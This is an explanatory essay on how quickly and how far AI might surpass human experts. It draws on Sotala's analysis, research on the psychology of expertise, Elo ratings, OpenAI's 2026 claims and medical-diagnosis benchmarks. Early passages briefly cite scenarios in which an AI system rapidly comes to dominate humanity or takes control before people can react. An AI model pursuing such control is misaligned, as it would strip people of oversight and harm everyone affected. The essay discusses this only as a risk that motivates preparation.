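# How easily AI could surpass human experts, and in which aspects of thought

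## What superhuman capability means and how it is measured

A machine has superhuman capability at a task when it does the task better than the best human. Calculators have long been superhuman at arithmetic. Chess programs became superhuman around the turn of the century, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Researchers disagree about how far and how soon machines could surpass people in work that takes wider judgment, such as science or politics.

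In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala of the Foundational Research Institute framed the disagreement as two questions: how much more capable than humans AI systems can become, and how easily, in time and resources, they could acquire superhuman capability. He looked for answers in the psychology of human expertise, then asked how machines might improve on two aspects of human thought, recognising patterns and simulating how a situation would develop.

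How far AI capabilities could rise, and how quickly, affects what preparations people need to make. If AI systems could become powerful enough to take control of the world before anyone had time to react, people would have to put safeguards in place beforehand. If capabilities grew over many decades and never went far past the human level, people could correct mistakes as they appeared. The speed of progress and its ceiling can also vary independently. Governments might still be unprepared if systems reached a modest ceiling within weeks, while people would have time for trial and error if systems took fifty years to approach a very high one.

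Sotala found that views vary widely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky think a fast leap in intelligence is possible, and each describes a scenario in which an AI system quickly comes to dominate humanity. Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence argue that the world's unpredictability limits the benefits of extra intelligence. Bill Hibbard and Sebastian Benthall think explosive growth is unlikely because a system needs knowledge as well as computing power, and knowledge takes time to acquire.

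Sotala concluded that the limits to prediction are real but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. He was less settled about how quickly this could happen. In a preprint he first wrote in September 2016, he judged it plausible that AI systems could become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks. The abstract of the revised manuscript no longer mentions days or weeks, and in the introduction he says only that one cannot rule out significant real-world capabilities "in a relatively brief time".

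### Definitions of intelligence and superintelligence

The most common definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is a much higher standard than superhuman capability at one task. A chess program does not meet it, however well it plays, and neither would a system that was only slightly better than people at everything.

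Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than humans. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom illustrated differences in quality with animals that cannot acquire human cognitive abilities even with intensive training. Such an animal may see and hear much the same things as its trainer. Sotala interprets the example in terms of learning, saying that the animal lacks the abilities it would need to predict from those observations which actions will succeed.

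This reading relies on the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Legg and Hutter collected 70 definitions from dictionaries, professional groups, psychologists and AI researchers, and argued that theirs kept what most of them had in common. Other definitions list particular abilities, such as the reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience named in a statement signed by 52 psychologists. Legg and Hutter answered that their definition already covers such abilities, because they all help people to achieve goals. It also covers a mind that lacks some of these abilities but reaches its goals by other means.

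They also gave the definition a mathematical form. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that represents success. The agent's intelligence is the average reward it can earn across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Nobody can compute this quantity exactly, so it serves as an ideal rather than a practical test.

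Sotala then restated his first question as how much better than humans AI systems can become at learning, from small amounts of data, to predict which actions best serve their goals. He assumed for the sake of discussion that expertise in any field consists of making such predictions.

The restatement makes a vague question more tractable, but it leaves out time and the amount of computation. Two systems that predict equally well from the same data count as equal, even if one needs a second and the other a year. Sotala therefore places a mind that is superintelligent in this sense among Bostrom's quality superintelligences. The advantages of speed and of large numbers of minds need separate treatment.

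Sotala's emphasis on small amounts of data raises another problem, because sample efficiency (how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level) is only one part of capability. A program that had read millions of books might give better legal advice than any lawyer while learning far less efficiently than a lawyer does. By Sotala's wording the program would do badly, though a client would have good reason to prefer it.

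Predicting the best action is also different from being able to take it, which may require hands, money or other people's consent. Defining expertise as prediction suits a chess player or a firefighter, whose goal is clear, better than a scientist, who has to decide which problem is worth years of work. Choosing a problem seems to be an action that serves a wider goal, such as understanding turbulence, so the definition still covers this case. But it may take decades to find out whether the choice was good, so the definition offers little help in measuring this kind of expertise.

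### The choice of human comparison

Whether a machine is better than humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Researchers might compare it with the average practitioner of a profession, the best individual alive, or a team of specialists with their usual instruments and software. These standards can differ greatly, and journalists and companies often switch between them without saying so.

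In engineering, organizations can do far more than any individual. Sotala notes that the design of a modern airplane or operating system is too complex for any single person to comprehend. Suppose a program designed a whole airliner that flew but burned twice as much fuel as its competitors. The program would have surpassed both the average engineer and the best one, since neither could have designed the airliner alone, but it would have done worse than every established aircraft manufacturer. An airline choosing whose aircraft to buy would care only about the comparison with manufacturers.

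The result also depends on the conditions of the comparison. An expert with ten minutes and no reference books is a weaker opponent than the same expert with a week and a library. A program that can submit a hundred answers and keep the best has an advantage over a person allowed only one. A fair statement of a superhuman result should therefore specify the task, the people, and the time, resources and number of attempts each side had.

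### The Elo rating

In competitive games there is a well-tested way to express how much better one player is than another. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess player, devised it for American chess around 1960. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so the expected score is the player's average points per game over a long match. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 rating points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, that could mean 91 wins and nine losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. A lead of 800 gives about 0.99.

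After each game, the organisers subtract the player's expected score from the actual one, multiply the difference by a constant, and add the product to the player's rating. Surprising results therefore change a rating much more than predictable ones. With a constant of 20, a favourite rated 400 points above the opponent gains about 2 points by winning and drops about 18 by losing.

The formula makes the choice of comparison easy to see. A hypothetical chess program has a rating of 3000. The ratings in the table are invented, though those of the two human players are close to real ones.

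| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Difference (d) | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical master | 2300 | +700 | 0.98 |
| The best human player | 2850 | +150 | 0.70 |
| A human team using a stronger chess program | 3500 | −500 | 0.05 |

The program is superhuman by the ordinary definition because it beats the best individual human. It easily beats the average expert, but against a team with good tools it would score about one point in twenty games.

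Elo ratings also suit Sotala's first question because the scale has no upper limit. A test with a fixed list of questions cannot show how far a system has surpassed people, because the score stops at 100 per cent once the system answers everything correctly. A rating can keep rising as long as some opponents are strong enough to sometimes beat or draw with the leader. However, ratings are relative. A 400-point lead means the same expected score anywhere on the scale, but it does not correspond to a fixed difference in intelligence. Ratings from separate groups of players are hard to compare unless some of their members have played each other. The most important limitation is that the method needs contests with clear winners, like chess games, and medicine has few of these.

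For other kinds of work, researchers estimate how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system can complete, a measure known as the system's time horizon. OpenAI used this measure in November 2025, according to an agency report in Lokmat Times, *AI to make more ‘significant discoveries’ by 2028 and beyond, says OpenAI* (2025). The company wrote that in software engineering, AI had gone within a few years from tasks that take a person seconds to tasks that take more than an hour. It expected AI to handle tasks of days or weeks soon, and said it did not know how to think about systems whose tasks would take a person centuries. Nobody has ever done a task that long alone, so there is no human performance to compare with.

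### How developers make current systems

Sotala's second question is about time and resources, and understanding where those go requires a rough idea of how today's general AI systems are made. At the core of these systems is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Numbers representing the input pass through successive layers. Each layer multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, applies another simple operation and passes the results on. At first the weights are random and the output is useless. Training measures the error in the output, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Computers repeat these steps an enormous number of times.

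The first stage of training a language model is pretraining on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. This is about 0.7 if the probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Many kinds of knowledge help the network lower this penalty. For example, it can reliably predict the last line of a worked calculation only if its weights support something like the calculation.

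Pretraining produces a model that continues text much as people would have written it. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from human raters. In mathematics and programming, they can also come from an automatic check, such as a test that runs the code. Researchers call these automatic scores verifiable rewards. They take little time and computing power to produce, which partly explains why progress has been so strong in those two fields.

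Test-time compute is the computation a trained system uses on a single problem. The system might use it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or to make many attempts and select one. The same model can do markedly better with more test-time compute. Developers also surround the model with a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The industry uses the term "agent" for a model that works through a harness towards a goal, taking one action after another. When someone reports that an AI system beat human experts, the result reflects the combination of model, harness and amount of computation, and changing the harness alone can change the score.

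OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2026 that the company's heaviest internal user had consumed about 100,000 tokens a month six years earlier, and that the top user now consumed about 500 billion, according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). That is a five-millionfold rise. In its post a year before, OpenAI had estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling about 40-fold a year, as Lokmat Times reported. Both figures are the company's own. If the second is even roughly right, a result that is very expensive today could become affordable to many people within a couple of years, and the cost of a first superhuman result is a poor guide to the cost of later ones.

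### Altman's claim of November 2026

Altman gave the token figures on 2 November 2026 at an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, where he also made one of the broadest claims of superhuman capability by the head of an AI company. He said that AI was "mostly not as smart as our smartest scientists" at the start of the year but was now "mostly smarter than them", and that it could do many parts of white-collar jobs. The Express Tribune ran the Anadolu news agency's account as *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026). Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists* quoted the word "mostly" in the text but left it out of the headline. A month later, at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, Altman predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress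 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

The main objection to Altman's claim is that he offered no concrete evidence, as the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg pointed out in *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*. He named no test and no group of scientists. "Mostly" could mean that AI is smarter at most scientific tasks or that it is smarter than most of the top scientists. Altman also had a commercial interest, since OpenAI announced agreements with the Abu Dhabi state oil company and the technology group G42 at the same event. In *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human Scientists*, the journalist Frank Landymore (2026) recalled that OpenAI was mocked after it credited its GPT-5 model with "PhD-level" intelligence the year before.

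Landymore conceded that in 2026 the older boast had come true, "sort of". He was referring to OpenAI's announcement that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. This is the nearest thing to evidence for Altman's claim, and mathematicians have disputed OpenAI's conduct. Dir.bg reported that one accused the company of unfairly using his research. Others complained that by publishing hundreds of further manuscripts, OpenAI had turned their profession into an unpaid checking service. The proofs appear technically sound, according to Dir.bg, but are so hard to read that analysing them in detail may take years. The National could not immediately verify the Millennium Prize claim independently.

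Altman told the Abu Dhabi audience that 10,000 agents, with "no hierarchy" among them, had produced the proof in about four days. That is about 40,000 agent-days, or 110 years of continuous work by a single agent. This is closest to Bostrom's collective category, and the natural human comparison is with all the mathematicians who had tried the problem, over a far longer period. If the proof is correct, the agents succeeded where all of them had failed, which would be a superhuman result by any of the standards above. It would still be a result on one problem, in a field where a proof can be checked line by line. OpenAI had already written in November 2025 that its systems could beat the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions but were "spikey", with serious weaknesses elsewhere.

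## How people become experts, and where practice does not help

Sotala turned to psychology because AI research had no precise theory of how a system acquires its abilities, while psychology had at least an outline of one. Psychologists attribute expertise to mental representations, the learned structures in memory that let a person see what a situation means and what to do about it. Experts usually see an answer at once, while novices have to reason their way to one and often get it wrong because they do not know which facts matter.

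### Klein's study of fire commanders

Part of this account comes from research that the psychologist Gary Klein did for the US Army in 1985. Standard models of decision-making assumed that people list their options, score each one on several criteria and choose the one with the highest total. Klein doubted that anyone could do this at a burning building. He expected fire commanders to compare only two options, which he thought was a radical idea. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes 32 incidents, based on interviews with 26 commanders who had an average of 23 years of experience. The interviewers identified 156 moments at which a commander could have acted differently and asked how he had decided what to do.

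In 127 of the 156 cases, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the usual action without considering even a second option. Commanders compared options side by side in fewer than 12 per cent of cases. They estimated that they had made 132 of the decisions in less than a minute each. Some commanders denied making decisions at all. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, recalled a firefighter who took his hoses into a burning house because spraying it from outside would have driven the fire deeper. He had considered the building's structure and its distance from neighbouring buildings, but it never occurred to him that he had a choice.

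Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. Commanders first match the scene to a type they know from experience, such as a garage fire. They then know which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what should happen next and how people usually respond. If the scene is ordinary, they order the usual response. If something does not fit, they look for another explanation. When they doubt a response, they imagine carrying it out. They go ahead if it works in their imagination, adjust it if it nearly works, and otherwise move on to the next response that comes to mind. They accept the first one that seems good enough, which may not be the best.

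One fire captain's experience shows how much expert judgment depends on expectations. He led his crew into a house and sprayed water on flames at the back of the ground floor, but it had little effect. The room was unusually hot and quiet. He did not know what was wrong, but he ordered his men out, and shortly afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement beneath them. The captain credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they had in the fires he knew.

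The story has changed in the retelling. In the version that Sotala took from Klein's later book, the officer is a lieutenant, the house has one storey and everyone is outside when the floor gives way. According to the original record, the house had two and a half storeys, and the captain was still inside because he thought one of his men was missing, then escaped through a window. The interview also took place ten years after the fire, so his account is weak evidence of what he was thinking in those few seconds.

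Another commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass. He imagined turning her over to attach the standard harness, and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. Attaching it from behind would have strained her back. He rejected a second type of strap for similar reasons. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, and ordered one. All this took less than a minute. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander had imagined each option quite carefully, but he had overlooked the size of the belt and had not thought of using a simple rope, which he later realised would have been better.

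Recognition helps little when a person has seen nothing similar before. At an oil pumping station, the local fire chiefs faced a fire unlike any they had seen and spent two days working out what to do. Commanders had to compare options or invent new ones in 12 of 22 decisions in that incident, compared with 17 of 134 in all the other incidents. They needed a week to contain the fire, and succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size.

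The study has clear weaknesses. It relied on people's memories, examined how commanders decided rather than whether they were right, and included no novices for comparison. Klein and colleagues offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. Two decades later, Klein wrote a paper with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his research on errors of judgment. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reported that researchers had since found the same way of deciding among military commanders, system designers and managers of offshore oil installations.

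### The chess-memory experiments

Chess allows a more controlled test of what experts recognise. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while weaker players often did not consider them. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon investigated what the stronger players saw by testing a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory on an empty board.

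Chase and Simon showed a chess master, a club player and a beginner positions from the middle of real games, each with about 25 pieces. After one look, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly from memory, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares instead, all three players could place only a few, and the master did no better than the others.

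The master lost his lead on the scrambled boards, so a better memory alone could not explain it. Chase and Simon concluded that he had stored thousands of common arrangements, which they called chunks. For example, a master sees a castled king behind its row of pawns as one familiar object, while a beginner sees four or five separate pieces. People can hold only a handful of items in mind after a brief look. A beginner who remembers one piece at a time therefore recalls four or five pieces, while five chunks of three or four pieces each come to roughly the master's 16. Players also put down several related pieces in quick succession and then paused before the next group, which supported this explanation.

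Three players are a very small sample, and later experiments with more people found that masters do have a slight advantage even on scrambled boards. This fits the theory, since a few familiar groups will turn up by chance and a master knows more of them. Simon thought that masters also recognize what to play from these patterns, and wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The experiments measured memory, so they support this view only indirectly.

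Kahneman and Klein reported Chase and Simon's estimate that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about 10,000 hours to become one, which is only five to ten new patterns an hour. If the estimate is roughly right, much of the time a person needs to become an expert goes into learning patterns, and each new player has to start from nothing.

### Practice and its critics

People build representations by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting what they expect next time. Without some sign of how well they are doing, they may repeat the same mistakes for years. The psychologist Anders Ericsson used the term "deliberate practice" for training that a teacher designs to improve a particular part of a performance, with immediate feedback and many chances to correct errors. The term excludes playing for fun and simply doing one's job.

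In 1993, Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer published a study of violin students in Berlin. By age 18, the best students had practised alone for about 7,400 hours on average, the good ones 5,300 and those training to be music teachers 3,400. Ericsson concluded that practice explains most of the difference between good and outstanding performers, and that talent matters much less than people think.

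Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested this conclusion in 2014 by combining the results of 88 studies, with about 11,000 participants in total. They calculated what share of the variance in performance, a measure of how widely people differ, was associated with differences in deliberate practice. This share is the square of the correlation between deliberate practice and performance.

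| Field | Share of variance that practice explains | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 0.51 |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 |
| Sports | 18% | 0.42 |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 |
| Professions | less than 1% | below 0.10 |
| All fields | 12% | 0.35 |

A correlation of 0.51 means that if a player's practice is one standard deviation above average, the best guess is that their performance is about half a standard deviation above average. This is a substantial effect, but about three quarters of the variance in performance at games is due to other things, such as talent, starting age and measurement error. Macnamara and Megha Maitra later repeated the violin study and found that the best students had practised no more than the good ones, though both groups had practised more than the weakest.

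Ericsson replied that the 2014 analysis had counted group sessions, lectures and other activities that did not meet his definition. He had a point, because his claim was about one demanding kind of training. But a very narrow definition makes the claim hard to test, since its defenders can exclude any practice that failed to produce results.

The figure for professions does not mean that training is useless. Almost everyone in a profession has already trained for years, so differences in practice can explain little of the remaining variation. Performance at work is also hard to measure, and measurement errors push correlations towards zero. The comparison between activities is more informative. As Sotala noted, practice made more difference in more predictable activities.

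### Occupations in which experience does not produce skill

In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on how well experienced people perform in different occupations. He sorted the occupations into two lists, which Sotala reproduced.

| Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|
| Accountants | Astrologers |
| Astronomers | Behavioural researchers |
| Chess masters | Clinical psychologists |
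| Grain inspectors | Counsellors |
| Insurance analysts | Court judges |
| Livestock judges | Intelligence analysts |
| Mathematicians | Lie-detector examiners |
| Photo interpreters | Parole officers |
| Physicists | Personnel selectors |
| Soil judges | Psychiatrists |
| Test pilots | Stockbrokers |
| Weather forecasters | University admissions staff |

The people in the first column mostly deal with things that stay the same while someone examines them, such as soil or grain, while those in the second mostly have to predict what other people will do. Shanteau also found that experts did better where outcomes were predictable, tasks were repeated, and feedback was good. For example, a weather forecaster predicts rain from the same kinds of measurements every day and soon knows whether it rained, whereas an intelligence analyst may get a different kind of question each time and never learn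 the answer.

However, expertise also varies within an occupation. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some parts of their work and poor at others. Auditors judge figures such as unpaid invoices well but may be much worse at spotting fraud. Even weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein called this fractionated expertise and thought it was the norm. If they are right, it is more useful to ask which of a doctor's judgments machines will surpass than to ask whether machines will surpass doctors.

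### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein began their joint paper expecting to disagree. Klein admired experts, while Kahneman had distrusted expert intuition since his time as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. There he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he remained just as confident about each new candidate.

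The two psychologists agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the field has high validity and the expert has practiced in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback. A field has high validity when the cues an expert can observe have stable relationships with what happens next, or with the results of possible actions. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct, since people feel about as confident in mistaken intuitions as in correct ones.

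Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well, because buildings usually give signs before they collapse. The care of newborn babies does too. Nurses in one intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were relying on. Some of these were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the signs to train new nurses.

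Picking shares, by contrast, gives traders no reliable cues to learn from, however much they practise. If public information reliably showed which share would rise, investors would already have bought it and the price would have gone up. An activity can still have high validity when its outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, skill improves the odds even though good players lose many hands.

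Clear feedback can also mislead people when their own actions produce it. In the early twentieth century, a physician became known for predicting which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them. His predictions kept coming true, so he had every reason to trust his intuition.

### The limit on mental simulation

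Besides recognizing patterns, experts have to work out how an unfamiliar situation came about or what a new action would do, as the commander on the overpass did. From studying such cases, Klein estimated that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causal factors and six transition states, which are the stages between the start of a process and its end. He suspected that the limit comes from working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using.

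One of Klein's examples was a professor who predicted how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a free market. He thought through how inflation, unemployment and the foreign exchange rate would change over a few stages. His forecast was fairly accurate, except that the government closed unproductive plants more cautiously than it had promised. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment, and relied mostly on their political views rather than on any such simulation.

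The numbers three and six are a rule of thumb for what people do in their heads, and people can handle far more with a notebook or a computer. The Polish case also shows that a small model with the right factors can do well. Adding government caution as a fourth factor might have improved the model, but adding twenty irrelevant ones would probably have made it worse.

Sotala argued that an AI system with a larger working memory might build much more detailed simulations. He also pointed out that human working memory is not like a computer's memory chips. Differences in people's working memory may partly reflect how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information. If so, a machine would need both more memory and good judgment about what to put in it.

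### What the research predicts for machines

Sotala assumed that machines would also depend on learned models that work roughly like mental representations. If so, machines should surpass people first where cues are stable and feedback is easy to get, since a computer can practise far more than a person has time for. They could also do better where memory limits people. A machine might store many more patterns than a chess master can learn in 10,000 hours, or follow more causes at once than a person can keep in mind.

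Two findings would count against this prediction. If machines stayed behind people for many years in a field with stable cues, quick feedback and plenty of data, practice would matter less than the theory implies. If simulations with thirty well-chosen factors predicted no better than those with three, human memory would not be what limits forecasts.

Kahneman and Klein inferred that nobody can forecast political events far ahead, partly because experts had done no better than ordinary newspaper readers. But people may also fail repeatedly because they cannot see the useful cues that exist, in which case the field only appears to have low validity. If a machine made accurate long-term political forecasts, that would show that the limit had been in the human forecasters.

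There is already some evidence against the predicted order. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, most of them clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at forecasting outcomes such as success at college and violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information that the judges had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case. Clinical psychologists are on Shanteau's list of poor performers, so formulas had passed experts in a field with bad feedback long before machines could beat a chess master.

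The formulas won mainly because the experts' judgments were poor. People often judge the same case differently on two occasions, while a formula always gives the same answer. A machine can therefore easily surpass experts where experience has taught them little, but not by much if the available cues barely predict the outcome. In chess, machines had to reach a much higher standard to beat the best people, and they had much more room to improve afterwards.

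## Recognising patterns in data and in people

The formulas that beat Meehl's clinical psychologists were simple. A researcher chose a few cues, such as school grades and test scores, gave each a weight and added them up. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. The formulas did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent. The two were about equal in the rest. The experts fell further behind when the information included an interview.

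Such formulas can use only cues that somebody has thought of and measured. Sotala noted that traditional machine learning had much the same limit. Engineers had to choose which features of the data a program would use, a laborious job known as feature engineering. Modern neural networks largely do without it, which is a good reason to expect them to detect cues that experts miss.

### How a network learns its own cues

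A black-and-white digital photograph is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each point. The first layer of a neural network applies its weights to one small patch at a time. Suppose a patch has just two points, and the weights are +1 and −1. A bright point beside a dark one, with values of 9 and 1, gives 9 − 1 = 8. Two equally bright points give 9 − 9 = 0. With these weights, the layer responds to edges and ignores plain surfaces. The next layer applies its own weights to the first layer's results, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners or fine stripes. Later layers can respond to an irregular outline or a face.

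Training sets these weights without anyone choosing them. If an irregular outline helps to predict whether a mole is cancerous, training strengthens the weights that respond to it. Researchers call this representation learning. Sotala compared it with how human experts learn which few cues in a situation matter. The comparison is loose, since a network may need many thousands of pictures, and some of its cues may have no name in any human language.

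### Training on opinions and on outcomes

The cues a network learns depend on which answers its training treats as correct. Suppose 1,000 people each have a mole photographed and removed, and a laboratory tests every mole for cancer. Before they know the results, doctors label each photograph as cancerous or benign, judging by colour. None of them has noticed a faint texture that is common in cancerous moles.

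| Appearance | Moles | Cancers at biopsy | Doctors' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, with the texture | 100 | 60 | Cancer |
| Dark, without it | 200 | 20 | Cancer |
| Pale, with the texture | 100 | 40 | Harmless |
| Pale, without it | 600 | 6 | Harmless |

A model trained on the doctors' labels learns to label dark moles as cancer. Texture doesn't help predict those labels, so the model doesn't learn to use it. The model flags 300 moles and catches 80 of the 126 cancers, or 63 per cent. Training it on a million more photographs labelled by the doctors would only make its answers match theirs more closely.

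A model trained on the biopsy results learns four risks: 60, 10, 40 and 1 per cent. If it flags the 200 moles with the texture, it catches 100 cancers, or 79 per cent of the total, and sends 100 fewer people for surgery. If it is allowed to flag 300, it can add half of the dark moles without the texture and should catch about 110 cancers.

The example assumes that someone removed every mole, but in practice doctors remove mainly the ones that worry them. If they left the pale moles alone, 46 of the 126 cancers would be missing from the training data, including the 40 that only the texture could reveal. The model might still learn from the dark moles that texture matters, but nobody would have checked whether this holds for pale ones. Outcome data often lack the cases that experts fail to suspect, because the experts decided whom to test.

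Recorded outcomes also depend on how people handled each case. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, which had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so good that they died less often than others. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

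### Diagnosis

In October 2026, the journal *Science* published a comparison of Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, with doctors. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 difficult cases, while general physicians managed 36.1 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which regularly publishes conferences at which an expert works through a hard case in front of colleagues. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) explains that they are essentially diagnostic puzzles with an answer confirmed by pathology. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft turned them into a test. The researchers used 304 consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025, so they did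 not select cases that suited their system, but the journal's editors had already chosen cases that were hard and instructive.

The physician or AI system being tested starts with two or three sentences about a patient. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever and cannot get enough oxygen. They can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a single final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers. If the file does not contain a requested test, the model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the request was on the wrong track. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and found none that gave the diagnosis away. Another model scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and its scores mostly agreed with those of physicians.

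MAI-DxO is a harness that has one language model play five doctors, including one who keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one who looks for evidence against the leading candidate, and one who objects to expensive tests of little value. Much of the system's accuracy comes from the underlying model. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* gave these results for the journal's cases.

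| Language model | Accuracy with a short prompt | Accuracy with MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |

GPT-5 alone did more than twice as well as the physicians. Its tests would have cost about $8,400 per case, and MAI-DxO cut this by about $3,000.

The human score depends heavily on the rules. Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds* reported that 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent in the 2025 version of the experiment, in which Microsoft barred them from using the internet. In the published version, physicians could consult reference materials and scored 36 per cent. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but access to references probably explains part of the rise. The physicians also worked alone, and Microsoft did not test the specialists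 or hospital teams who usually handle such cases. The result shows that the system beat typical generalists at puzzles outside their daily work, but not that it could beat the best diagnosticians.

Microsoft also tested 325 cases from emergency departments. The system diagnosed 80.3 per cent of these correctly and the physicians 46.8 per cent. These cases are closer to ordinary medicine, but Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* pointed out that they include only admitted patients with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis. The researchers left out patients who went directly to intensive care.

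The answer key was also imperfect. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the 488 records in the wider collection and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13 of them, or 18 per cent. If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, a perfect diagnostician would lose marks on them, and a system that made the same mistakes as the original doctors would gain marks.

Other tests give a more mixed picture. A Harvard-led team tested an OpenAI model on real cases from a Boston emergency department. At triage, the model gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis in about 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 and 50 per cent for two physicians. Hoodline's *Boston’s New AI Hotshot Out-Triages ER Docs, Study Finds* (2026) added that the gap shrank as more information was entered in the chart. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) noted that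 the model worked from text alone, while doctors at a bedside also have to interpret images, sounds and nonverbal cues.

Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 language models on 29 standard cases during 2025, giving them the information in stages. The models often failed to draw up a proper list of possible diseases but were much better at naming the final diagnosis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses, Mass General Brigham study*. A model may recognise a disease once the decisive test result is in without having considered it earlier. Patients need both skills, because a doctor orders the decisive test only after thinking of the disease. Many of those models are now out of date, so the finding is only weak evidence about the newest ones.

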